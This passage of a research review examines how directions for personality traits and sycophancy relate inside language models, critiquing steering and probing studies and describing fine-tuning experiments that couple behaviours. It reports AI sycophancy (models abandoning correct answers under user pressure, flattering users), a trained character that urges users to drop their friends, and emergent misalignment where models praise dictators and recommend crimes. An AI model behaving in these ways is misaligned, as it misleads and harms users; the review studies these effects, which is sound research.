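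The pattern of angles was much the same in all four models. Openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness overlapped positively with one another, and neuroticism pointed away from conscientiousness and extraversion. The ten cosines correlated at 0.90 to 0.99 between any two models, which rules out random starting weights as the main source of the pattern. The similarity could come from the training data, since the models learned from similar kinds of text, but it could also come from the method, since Li and colleagues used the same one to find the directions in every model.

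Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, computed a separate direction for each end of the five traits, such as "nervous" and "calm". They call the directions approximately orthogonal, meaning roughly at right angles, but several pairs overlap heavily:

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.60 |
| Calm and careless | −0.71 |

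Feng and colleagues attribute the overlap between "nervous" and "careless" to text in which anxiety accompanies reduced attention or poor motor control. They explain the other pairs similarly, through stereotypes such as the steady, reliable person who stays calm. These explanations apply the co-occurrence argument to behaviours, but they are conjectures. Feng and colleagues did not count how often the traits appear together in any training text, or compare such counts with the cosines.

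In all four of Li and colleagues' models, neuroticism has a negative cosine with conscientiousness, between −0.30 and −0.50, so anxiety and carelessness overlap there too. But extraversion has a positive cosine with conscientiousness, between 0.16 and 0.50, which implies that "outgoing" and "careless" should point away from each other. Feng and colleagues instead found a cosine of 0.64 between those two, which they explain by a stereotype of outgoing people as impulsive. A stereotype of outgoing people as energetic and organised could have explained the opposite result just as easily, so the explanation cannot be tested without counts from the training text.

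### The main axes of 240 traits

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 240 traits, from "methodical" to "flippant", in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each trait, they used five pairs of prompts, one in each pair to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it, and took the difference in means between the replies. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of vectors varies most.

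In Gemma and Qwen, four axes accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the 240 directions. In Llama, seven did. As a rough estimate, if all 240 vectors had the same length when measured from their average, fitting 70 per cent of their variation into four dimensions would require a typical cosine between them of at least 0.34, positive or negative. With seven dimensions, the minimum would be about 0.26. Crowding cannot explain overlaps of this size, because each model has thousands of dimensions, enough to keep the directions much further apart.

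The first axis runs from traits such as calm, methodical and conscientious to traits such as impulsive, flippant and mercurial. Traits took similar positions along it in each pair of models, with correlations above 0.81. In Qwen and Llama, the second axis runs from analytical to intuitive and the third from accessible to erudite. Gemma's second axis differs somewhat, running from understated to expansive.

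One end of the first axis resembles the usual manner of a chat assistant. Lu and colleagues found something similar when they repeated the analysis with several hundred directions for roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. The model's ordinary replies lay close to one end of the first role axis but nearer the middle of the others. The largest component that traits share may therefore be how far a reply departs from the assistant's usual manner. The co-occurrence argument depends on latent factors of this kind, but this one could come from chat training as well as from pretraining text.

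The axes also depend on the list of traits. Lu and colleagues compiled it with the help of a language model, and it contains many near-synonyms, such as "flippant", "irreverent" and "goofy". A quality with more words on the list accounts for a larger share of the variation, so the number of axes applies to this list and does not measure how many independent behaviours a model has.

### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

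The angle between two behaviour directions measures how much they overlap, and a probe tests whether a model represents the two behaviours separately. Probes also succeed in cases where training cannot be the reason, so a successful probe is not enough to show that training gave each behaviour its own component.

Probes for harmful requests score about 0.9 on OLMo when the model is still close to its random starting weights and has had almost no opportunity to learn what harm is. The probes are probably detecting particular words. Even an untrained network gives each token its own random vector, and traces of these vectors survive in later layers. If harmful requests often contain "bomb" or "poison" and harmless ones rarely do, a probe can learn to detect those words. A fair test would run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and count only the improvement over that score. It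 would also include harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

Lu and colleagues compared the chat version of Gemma with its base version, which has had only pretraining. The first three role axes in the two versions had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and the vectors for individual roles had cosines above 0.99. Lu and colleagues infer that chat models probably inherit these axes from pretraining. However, they measured both versions on replies written by the chat version, so the similarity may partly come from the shared text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide better evidence of inheritance, because their base model wrote its own text and the resulting directions could steer the chat model.

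Language models also appear to represent arbitrary XORs of features linearly. The XOR, or "exclusive or", of two features is 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. An example is whether a reply either mentions a price or contains a question, but not both. Tracking this has no obvious use for predicting text. A model could also have a direction for each feature without representing their XOR linearly. If it only adds one vector for each feature present, the four possible replies lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and no straight line separates the two where the XOR is 1 from the other two.

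A single neuron can make the XOR available. If a and b are the two features, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 only when both are present, and

XOR = a + b − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1).

A layer contains thousands of neurons that each combine many features, so it may by accident contain the terms needed to compute the XOR of two features. A linear probe can then find the XOR even if training never favoured it and no later layer uses it. Linear separability is therefore a poor test of the co-occurrence argument, because examples may be separable by features that don't help the model predict.

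A probe for an ordinary behaviour can also learn an XOR by mistake. Suppose that every reply in the contrast set agrees with the user, and half of them also flatter. Flattery is then present exactly when the XOR of flattery and agreement is 0, so a probe that detects a low XOR classifies the whole set correctly. The same probe misclassifies every reply that disagrees with the user, because the XOR is 1 when those replies flatter and 0 when they don't. Testing the probe on all four combinations of the two behaviours reveals the mistake.

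### Three possible sources of the same angle

The overlap between "nervous" and "careless" could come from the training text, if writers often describe anxious people as making mistakes. It could also come from meaning, since both words describe somebody who is not fully in control, and a model that represents control for any reason could use that component for both. Or it could come from the prompts. Without steering, Feng and colleagues' model scored 96 out of 100 for calm, 94 for dependable and 3 for careless. Prompts that suppress nervousness or carelessness would therefore keep the model close to its usual manner, while prompts that bring out either trait would move it away. The difference in means for each trait would then include this departure from the usual manner, which Lu and colleagues' first axis also seems to reflect.

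Agreement between models does not favour any of these explanations, because each would produce high correlations between the models' patterns of angles. Models from different companies learn from overlapping text, the trait words have the same meaning in all of them, and researchers usually construct prompts the same way for every model in a study. The same ambiguity affects the directions for different kinds of sycophancy.

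Researchers can test how prompts affect a direction without retraining the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed the evil direction from three kinds of text: descriptions of a character, dialogue and narration. Averaged over tests in all three formats, each version raised the model's score for evil by 10 to 13 points out of 100, from a starting score below 2. The direction therefore does not depend on a single format, although all three versions were based on the same idea of what counts as evil. A similar comparison for pairs of traits would show whether the angle between "outgoing" and "careless" changes sign with the prompts or with the model.

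The effects of training text and meaning are harder to separate. A researcher could count how often each pair of traits occurs together in a large sample of text and compare the counts with the cosines, but related meanings could explain any match. To rule that out, the researcher would have to change how often two behaviours occur together in the training text while keeping their definitions and the prompts the same.

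## Sycophancy as a test case

Researchers have gone further with sycophancy than with any other family of behaviours in connecting the angles between directions to the effects of steering. Vennemeyer and colleagues divide sycophancy into sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, and compare both with genuine agreement. They conclude that all three can be separated geometrically and steered separately. Later studies using other prompts, models and tests have had more mixed results.

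### Three behaviours in one dataset

In a typical example, a user says, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks. Replying 5 is sycophantic agreement. Replying 6 when the user has also said 6 is genuine agreement. Praise is a flattering phrase before the answer, such as "You are brilliant". The researchers constructed such replies for arithmetic problems and for eight sets of simple facts, such as which country a city is in.

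They varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently, so praise accompanies both true and false claims. This prevents the confounding that occurs when a missing combination gives two behaviours the same difference in means. They also varied the wording so that a direction for praise would not just detect certain adjectives. For example, "perfectly adequate" counts as neutral and "terribly effective" as praise.

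Vennemeyer and colleagues used a knowledge filter to avoid counting mistakes made from ignorance as sycophancy. It kept only questions that the model could answer reliably when nobody suggested an answer. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best, even when they reworded the question, and the model had to give it in at least 80 per cent of 50 attempts.

### From one direction to two

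For each behaviour and layer, the researchers computed one direction per dataset and took the main axis these directions shared. In Alibaba's chat model Qwen3-30B, the axes for the two kinds of agreement almost coincide in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine falls to about 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.07 at layer 25, then rises somewhat from layer 35 onward. The axis for praise has a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement axes at every layer. Four other models show the same pattern.

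Classification errors are consistent with the angles. In early layers, a classifier mistook 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements for genuine agreement, but only 24 for disagreement. In late layers, it mistook 749 for genuine agreement.

The two kinds of agreement could share a large component even though the cosine between their directions is only 0.07, as a simple model shows. Suppose a reply's activation has a first coordinate of 1 if it agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and a second coordinate of k if it is correct and −k if it is wrong. Genuine agreement is then at (1, k) and sycophantic agreement at (1, −k). In a balanced set, the direction for each kind, measured against all the other replies, is proportional to its vector, so the cosine between the two directions is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²).

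| Layer | Cosine | Strength of correctness relative to agreement, k |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

In this model, the directions approach a right angle even though the agreement component never weakens. The correctness component, which has opposite signs in the two directions, grows until it cancels agreement's contribution to the cosine. The measurements don't show whether Qwen works this way, but they are compatible with a shared component as large at layer 25 as at layer 5.

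The choice of token also affects the direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, the directions computed from arithmetic and from general facts had a cosine similarity of 0.68 when both came from the last token of the reply, and −0.12 when both came from two tokens earlier.

### Steering one behaviour at a time

In the latest version of the paper, steering Qwen3-30B changed the targeted behaviour by 16.63 percentage points and the others by 1.02. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where targeting praise changed it by 38.75 points and other behaviour by 7.89.

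The controlled tests are less demanding for the two kinds of agreement than these figures suggest. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. The researchers therefore steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. A direction for agreement in general would pass both tests. Steering it upwards would increase only sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and steering it downwards would mainly reduce genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already close to zero.

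The evidence for praise doesn't have this problem, but it rests on an artificial measure. The researchers made each reply begin with "you are", let the model add an adjective, and had a classifier rate the result as positive, neutral or negative. This measures how flattering the model is when it has to describe the user, rather than how often it volunteers praise.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed each behaviour's directions from the activations and tested whether the others were still detectable. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the directions for sycophantic agreement reduced that behaviour's AUROC to between 0.44 and 0.55, while praise remained detectable. In early layers, removing either kind of agreement made the other harder to detect. Steering a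 behaviour still worked after they removed the other two behaviours' directions from its steering vector.

In the middle layers, this test adds little evidence beyond the cosines, because removing one of two nearly perpendicular directions hardly changes the other. In the simple model with k = 0.93, removing the direction for genuine agreement, (1, 0.93), changes the direction for sycophantic agreement from (1, −0.93) to about (0.93, −1.00). Most of the general agreement component remains and could be why the steering works.

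### How the selectivity ratio depends on its floor

The researchers also steered Qwen3-30B on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with a user's suggested answer added. In one example, the user asks what is underneath Denver Airport and suggests a secret military base. The unsteered model agreed with false suggestions in 49.8 per cent of its answers and with true ones in about 6 per cent, so steering had room to raise or lower sycophantic agreement. Steering had much smaller effects than in the controlled tests, even when the researchers raised its strength from 4 to 32.

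The paper summarises such results with a selectivity ratio:

selectivity = |change in the target| / max(ε, |largest change in another behaviour|).

The floor, ε, prevents division by zero. The first version gives 0.01 as an example value, while the latest uses one percentage point. The table applies both values to the direction for sycophantic agreement.

| Steering strength | Change in sycophantic agreement | Change in genuine agreement | Ratio with floor of 0.01 | Ratio with floor of 1 |
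|---|---|---|---|---|
| −32 | −4.5 points | −0.2 points | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| +32 | +2.9 points | +0.1 points | 29 | 2.9 |

The first version reported a selectivity of 25.7, roughly the average of 22.5 and 29, and the latest reports 4.5. Both calculations use the same model answers, but the latest uses a higher floor, which treats any side effect below one point as one point. With 2,451 answers, a change of 0.1 points is only two or three answers, so the higher selectivity figure depends heavily on a few answers.

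Steering at −32 reduced sycophantic agreement by about 9 per cent and genuine agreement by about 3 per cent, relative to their starting rates. By this measure, the effect on the target was about three times as large as the side effect.

Averaging the ratios across layers can also inflate the result. Suppose steering at one layer changes the target by 20 points and another behaviour by 5, and steering at a second layer changes them by 0.7 and 0.01. The ratios are 4 and 70, which average 37, but the ratio of the total changes is about 4. The first version averaged ratios this way and reported 36.8 for praise in Llama-3.1-8B. The changes in the latest version, 38.75 and 7.89, have a ratio of 4.9.

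### When both kinds of agreement can fall

A better test starts with high rates of both kinds of agreement and tries to reduce only one. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, ran such a test on Llama-3-8B. For each topic, the user took opposite sides in different conversations, for example "Cats are better than dogs" in some and "Dogs are better than cats" in others. If the model agreed with each side more than 60 per cent of the time, Buchan counted the topic as sycophantic. Topics with a clear factual answer, such as the shape of the Earth, were the comparison.

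The steering direction was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. Steering reduced agreement on sycophantic topics from 93 per cent by 89 per cent of that starting rate, and agreement with correct facts from 96 per cent by 14 per cent of that starting rate. The model therefore also became less likely to agree that the Earth is round. A test using only false claims would not have revealed this side effect.

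The difference between the two reductions is hard to explain geometrically. The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied distinct subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both (the ratio was between 0.90 and 0.97). A uniform reduction in the log odds of agreement doesn't explain the difference either. If topics within each group behaved alike, a uniform reduction large enough to produce the drop on sycophantic topics would have lowered factual agreement to about 16 per cent, but it stayed at about 82 per cent.

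Buchan suggests that later processing may protect factual answers, or that a few attention heads carry a distinction that is hard to see in the activation as a whole. The side effects of steering along a direction also depended on context. The main test asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. In that setting, a weaker version of the steering reduced agreement with correct facts by only 3 per cent. With a neutral prompt, the same weaker steering reduced it from 100 to 70 per cent, and sycophantic agreement was almost absent before any steering. These results come from one model, however, and the same method had little effect on Mistral-7B.

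### Why a coarse direction still works

Even if agreement and praise are separable, earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with one direction because a difference in means combines everything that distinguishes sycophantic examples from non-sycophantic ones. Suppose half the sycophantic examples show only agreement, with direction (1, 0), and half show only praise, with direction (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each behaviour's direction, so adding this average increases both behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite a more general result by Nora Belrose, that a difference in means overlaps with every admissible linear encoding of a concept, even when the labels mix several phenomena.

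In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from multiple-choice questions about opinions, using pairs of replies that differed only in the letter chosen. They then used it to steer open-ended replies to users with mistaken beliefs. A second model scored these replies for sycophancy. The score rose from 23 to 50 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 in OLMo 3.

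A direction may reduce sycophancy without overlapping much with the direction for sycophancy itself. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Alam and colleagues (2026) steered models with directions for doubtful or scrutinising characters. These reduced sycophancy 68 to 98 per cent as much as a direction made for that purpose, although they were largely independent of it geometrically. Successfully steering a behaviour with a direction therefore doesn't show that the direction represents that behaviour.

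### Two models, two arrangements

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divide sycophantic agreement into giving in on a fact and adopting a user's opinion. In the conversations they studied, the assistant corrected a false claim or responded neutrally to an opinion, and the user then objected with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong". The researchers compared the replies in which the model gave in with those in which it held its position. The table gives AUROC for probes and, for steering, the range in percentage points over which the sycophancy rate moved.

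| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the factual and opinion directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe on factual and on opinion examples | 0.98, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion and on factual examples | 0.93, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Factual sycophancy, steered with its own and the other direction | 68, 64 | 22, 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy, steered with its own and the other direction | 80, 82 | 59, 19 |

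In Gemma, either direction works about equally well for both kinds of sycophancy. In Llama, each direction works best for its own kind but still has some effect on the other, even though the two directions are nearly at right angles. Using two directions in Llama reduced opinion sycophancy to 7 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a combined direction.

A probe could still distinguish factual from opinion sycophancy almost perfectly in both models. In Gemma, the two kinds are therefore linearly separable, but they have almost the same direction and are not causally separable.

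Some of the overlap in Gemma may come from stock phrases. In the published examples, Gemma gives in on a fact with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and on an opinion with "You're right to push back." A classifier given only the text of Gemma's replies had an AUROC of 0.97 for factual sycophancy and 0.91 for opinion sycophancy, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. Gemma's phrases also compliment the user, so a contrast set taken from its natural replies mixes giving in with something close to praise. The constructed examples of Vennemeyer and colleagues avoid that problem but are less like real conversations.

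### A direction that disappeared on new questions

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model is about to give in. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then challenged the answers. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8 per cent of cases, and Llama did so in 43.1 per cent. The researchers computed a difference in means from the activation just before the second answer.

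The directions had an AUROC as high as 0.81 in Qwen and 0.71 in Llama on the examples used to compute them, but at best 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama on held-out questions. Qwen's 0.81 came from a pilot with 52 examples in a space of 1,536 dimensions, where a difference in means can separate almost any arbitrary labelling. A direction for whether the user had challenged the answer scored 1.00 on new questions, so the method itself worked.

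This null result covers single directions at one position in two small models. It doesn't directly contradict Vennemeyer and colleagues, who read the activation after the reply. Detecting agreement at that point is easier than predicting it, because the text already shows whether the model has agreed. Aamir and Bin Adil also cite Genadi and colleagues, who could steer sycophancy through a few attention heads but not with directions from the full activation. A claim to have found a direction for giving in therefore needs at least a test on new questions.

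### What co-occurrence predicts

If agreement and praise appear together more often than chance in the training text, their directions should overlap. The small cosine between them seems to count against this prediction, but the balanced design could hide an overlap that comes from topic. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, found excessive praise in 41.9 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies about moral reasoning and 0.3 per cent of its replies about chemistry. If uncritical agreement is also more common in moral discussions, topic could link the two behaviours in training. But when every example in a contrast set is about arithmetic, the topic component cancels out of the difference in means. Directions computed from a mixture of topics, with each behaviour at its natural rate, would be a fairer test.

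The two kinds of agreement share their wording and much of their context, so the argument predicts a shared component plus one that reflects whether the claim is true. The observed angles fit this prediction, but they also have a simpler explanation. A network has to compute 18 − 12 before it can represent that the user is wrong, so early layers could contain only a general agreement signal regardless of the training text.

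The difference between Gemma and Llama is harder to explain by co-occurrence in pretraining, because models from different companies are pretrained on overlapping text. It is more likely to come from differences in later training or in the phrases each model tends to use.

Nobody appears to have compared how often agreement and praise occur together in a model's training data with the angle between their directions. Yang and colleagues came close by measuring how far samples of training data extend along their sycophancy direction. Pretraining text scored below average in all three models. Example conversations for instruction training scored about as high as preference data (pairs of replies with one marked as better), and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model were collections of example conversations. But measuring along a single direction cannot separate agreement from praise.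 The highest-scoring datasets also tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the scores may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much three preference datasets favoured agreement when the user's claim was valid and when it was not. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

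| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people preferred more agreeable replies both when agreement was appropriate and when it was not. Training on these preferences could strengthen a component shared by both kinds of agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that data with many valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. They did not score praise separately, so we cannot tell from their figures how often praise accompanies agreement.

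Such a count might also miss the cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of correct answers OLMo 3 abandoned under pressure rose from 12 to 32 per cent during training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Yang and colleagues used a different test and found a rise of only about three points at the same stage. A search of the training pairs found 11 conversations, or 0.004 per cent, in which a user corrected a fact, and none contained sycophantic agreement.

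In half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred reply and a small one wrote the rejected reply. The large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent, and training with the preferences reversed produced 0.6 per cent. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset. The latent factor may be which model wrote a reply, and features of the large model's style may be associated with its tendency to give in. Counting explicit cases of agreement and praise would not detect such a link.

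## Training experiments that make two behaviours co-occur

To test whether co-occurrence causes behaviours to overlap, researchers have to control the training text. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Couplings* with pairs of behaviours that a model would not normally connect, such as a preference for owls and a preference for acacia trees. They call two behaviours coupled if fine-tuning a model to show one also brings out the other. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small dataset.

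### One character with two behaviours

In the first of the experiment's two stages, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two behaviours. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics and quantum computing to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and persuades people to give up their human friends. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the documents in six formats, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed them with about as many words of ordinary web text and trained the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining.

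In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour. For Ducky, these were science questions answered in the voice of a rubber duck. They then asked the model ten questions about the second behaviour, sampled ten replies to each, and had another language model judge whether each reply showed that behaviour.

| Training | Replies with the second behaviour |
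|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Documents only | 0% |
| First behaviour only | 0% |
| Documents, then a behaviour similar to the first | 0–10% |
| Documents, then the first behaviour | 23–93% |

The last row covers all three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. For example, a model trained on Ducky's documents and then on rubber-duck science told users to let troubled friendships go. Two other judge models gave nearly the same range.

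Hahm and colleagues tested whether any further training would have had this effect (fourth row). They replaced owls with eagles or cats, quantum research with chemistry or artificial intelligence, and the rubber duck with Mickey Mouse or a classroom teacher. They ran this test only in Qwen, where training on the original behaviour had produced rates of 49 to 93 per cent.

The coupling does not always work in both directions. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on the second behaviour instead, the first appeared in 100 per cent of replies for Acaciawl and 97 per cent for Quanquer, but never for Ducky. They suggest that training on the answers discouraging friendship, none of which used a duck's voice, taught the model not to use that voice. As with the side effects of steering, a cosine could not have predicted this asymmetry.

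### A link through a third behaviour

Hahm and colleagues then added 1,000 documents for each character that paired its second behaviour with a new, third one. In Acaciawl's documents, those who love acacia trees have Gumi as their favourite city. In Quanquer's, those who want to conquer humanity also want a Dyson sphere, a vast structure enclosing a star, around Polaris. In Ducky's, an assistant that wants a user to itself recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. The researchers trained Qwen on both sets of documents, then fine-tuned it on the first behaviour alone. The third behaviour appeared in 100 per cent of replies for Acaciawl, 71 per cent for Quanquer and 64 per cent for Ducky.

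A judge model checked all 8,098 documents and found none that gave the first and third behaviours to the same character. The new documents also left out the original characters' names. A behaviour that co-occurs with two others can link them even if those two never appear together, just as other words can restore the associations between months after researchers erase those associations from the counts. Someone who searched the training data for documents containing both linked behaviours would find no reason to expect the link.

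### Steering at a right angle

A model can show the second behaviour without the second stage of training. When a model had been trained only on the documents, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asking for the first behaviour had a similar effect to the second stage. So did steering with a difference-in-means vector for the first behaviour.

| Second behaviour in Qwen | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
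|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted for the first behaviour | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Steered towards the first behaviour | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Steered, with the second behaviour's direction removed | 70% | 80% | 60% |

Training on the documents had therefore already linked the two behaviours, although the link did not show in the model's ordinary replies. The same prompts and the same kind of steering did not produce the second behaviour in a model that had not been trained on the documents.

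The last row tests whether overlapping directions explain the effect of steering. If w₁ and w₂ are the directions for the two behaviours, the researchers replaced w₁ with

w₁ − (w₁·w₂ / |w₂|²) w₂,

which is perpendicular to w₂. The new vector still produced the first behaviour in up to 100 per cent of replies. If side effects depended only on the angle between the steering vector and the second behaviour's direction, the second behaviour should have disappeared. It didn't, so a cosine of zero does not guarantee causal separability.

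The steering percentages are rough. Each is the highest rate across 32 layers and several strengths, and each setting had only ten replies, so 60 and 70 per cent differ by a single reply. Choosing the best setting also overstates the typical effect. But the model without the documents stayed at zero in every setting, so chance probably doesn't explain six to nine replies out of ten.

One possible explanation is that later layers connect the behaviours, as in the example of perpendicular directions for agreement and flattery. A preference for owls might activate what the model has learned about Acaciawl, which in turn makes acacia trees more likely. The vector may also still contain part of a shared component. With directions s + u and s + v, as before, removing the second from the first leaves

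(1 − c)s + u − cv,

where c is the cosine between the original directions. If c is 0.5, half of the shared component remains. The control rules out explanations that rely on the angle alone, but a shared component could still carry the coupling if later layers respond to s separately from v.

Hahm and colleagues show that training text can couple behaviours. They do not report the cosine between the two behaviours' directions before and after training on the documents, so we don't know whether the training turns those directions towards each other, which is the prediction that matters most for the geometric argument.

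They could also suppress the second behaviour by training the model, before the second stage, to be less likely to give replies showing it. Fine-tuning then produced the first behaviour in 98 to 100 per cent of replies and the second in none. This works only if someone already knows which behaviour to suppress.

### Co-occurrence or a stated rule

The documents paired the two behaviours and also presented the relationship between them as real and established, as the researchers had told Gemini to do. For Acaciawl, the instructions described preferring owls and acacia trees as a marker of the character and said that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. A model could learn this as a rule and apply it when fine-tuning makes it prefer owls. The same rule would explain why training it to prefer cats or eagles rarely made it prefer acacia trees.

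The coupling was just as selective for the other two characters, which had no such rule about alternatives, but their documents gave reasons for the link. Quanquer studies quantum computing because it is a means of conquest, and the assistant recommends whisky because the gift should cause a quarrel. In the composition experiment, the instructions for Acaciawl made a love of acacia trees a sign of having Gumi as a favourite city, and vice versa, so a model might reach Gumi by chaining two stated rules.

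To isolate co-occurrence, the experiment would need documents that show both behaviours in one character without commenting on the connection. It would also need a control in which the same behaviours appear equally often but in different characters. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the pairing and how much comes just from the model having read about the second behaviour.

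Documents about the character also made up half the words in the first stage, whereas text showing any one pair of behaviours is a tiny part of a normal pretraining corpus. Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism and the effect of realistic data mixtures to later work.

### Behaviours shown in stories

Stories that show traits without explaining them come closer to bare co-occurrence. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned the chat model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about humans, half with a helpful character and half with a dismissive one. In 2,000 stories of each kind, somebody told the character not to do something, and the character then started talking about bees if helpful or crows if dismissive. The other 4,000 stories had no such moment. For some models, the researchers swapped the two topics.

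When a user told the fine-tuned assistant not to do something, it adopted the helpful character's quirk in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk became the more common one. The model had evidently learned to link each character's manner with its quirk, without needing a story to state, for example, that helpful people talk about bees. The assistant's own manner then determined which quirk was more common.

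Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways, so the researchers also ran a more tightly controlled version with GPT-4.1. They generated each story with a blank in place of a university's name, which appeared on objects such as cups and sweatshirts, and filled in the blank afterwards. The assistant adopted the quirk of characters from elite universities in 49.6 per cent of conversations and that of characters from other universities in 21.7 per cent. The stories came from the same process apart from the name, so the model must have linked each quirk to the kind of university. It must also represent the assistant as more like the characters from elite universities, although nothing in the stories concerned an AI.

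In another experiment, characters in the training stories gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language showed enjoyment, dislike or neither. The assistant later chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66 per cent of the time after stories of enjoyment, 43 per cent after neutral stories and 16 per cent after stories of dislike. The characters never stated a preference, so the assistant could not have been copying a phrase.

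These results make it less likely that couplings depend on explicit rules, but couplings may still depend on how much of the training data demonstrates them. The link between a character type and its quirk was much weaker when the researchers trained a base model on stories diluted with pretraining-like text.

### Warmth and sycophancy

Similar couplings occur between behaviours that nobody deliberately linked. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the researchers had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer in style while preserving their content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies.

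The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The difference was 11 points when the user also stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Most models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable.

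Ibrahim and colleagues also rewrote the same replies in a cold style and fine-tuned three of the models on them. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the errors. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, much as prompting for Ducky's voice brought out his views on friendship.

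Ibrahim and colleagues predicted this result from co-occurrence before running the experiment. People who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, so the two behaviours should appear together in human text. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the result could also come from human raters rewarding warmth over correctness when they compare replies. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the models had already been trained on both human text and human ratings, and nobody counted how often warmth and false agreement occur together in either dataset.

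The definitions of warmth and sycophancy also overlap. The researchers included "validating language" in the warmth they trained, and validating a user who is wrong is close to sycophancy. They checked 50 rewritten replies against the originals, but a rewrite can preserve every fact and still teach a model to sound approving. Some of the coupling may come from this overlap instead of from a link between two distinct behaviours.

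### From insecure code to broad misalignment

The best-known coupling is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent for a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

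Nadaf contrasts two explanations. In the first, the training examples serve as evidence about what kind of author writes them, so the model changes its behaviour wherever it represents that author. In the second, training on the narrow task changes directions that other behaviours also happen to use. The first explanation requires a link that exists before fine-tuning.

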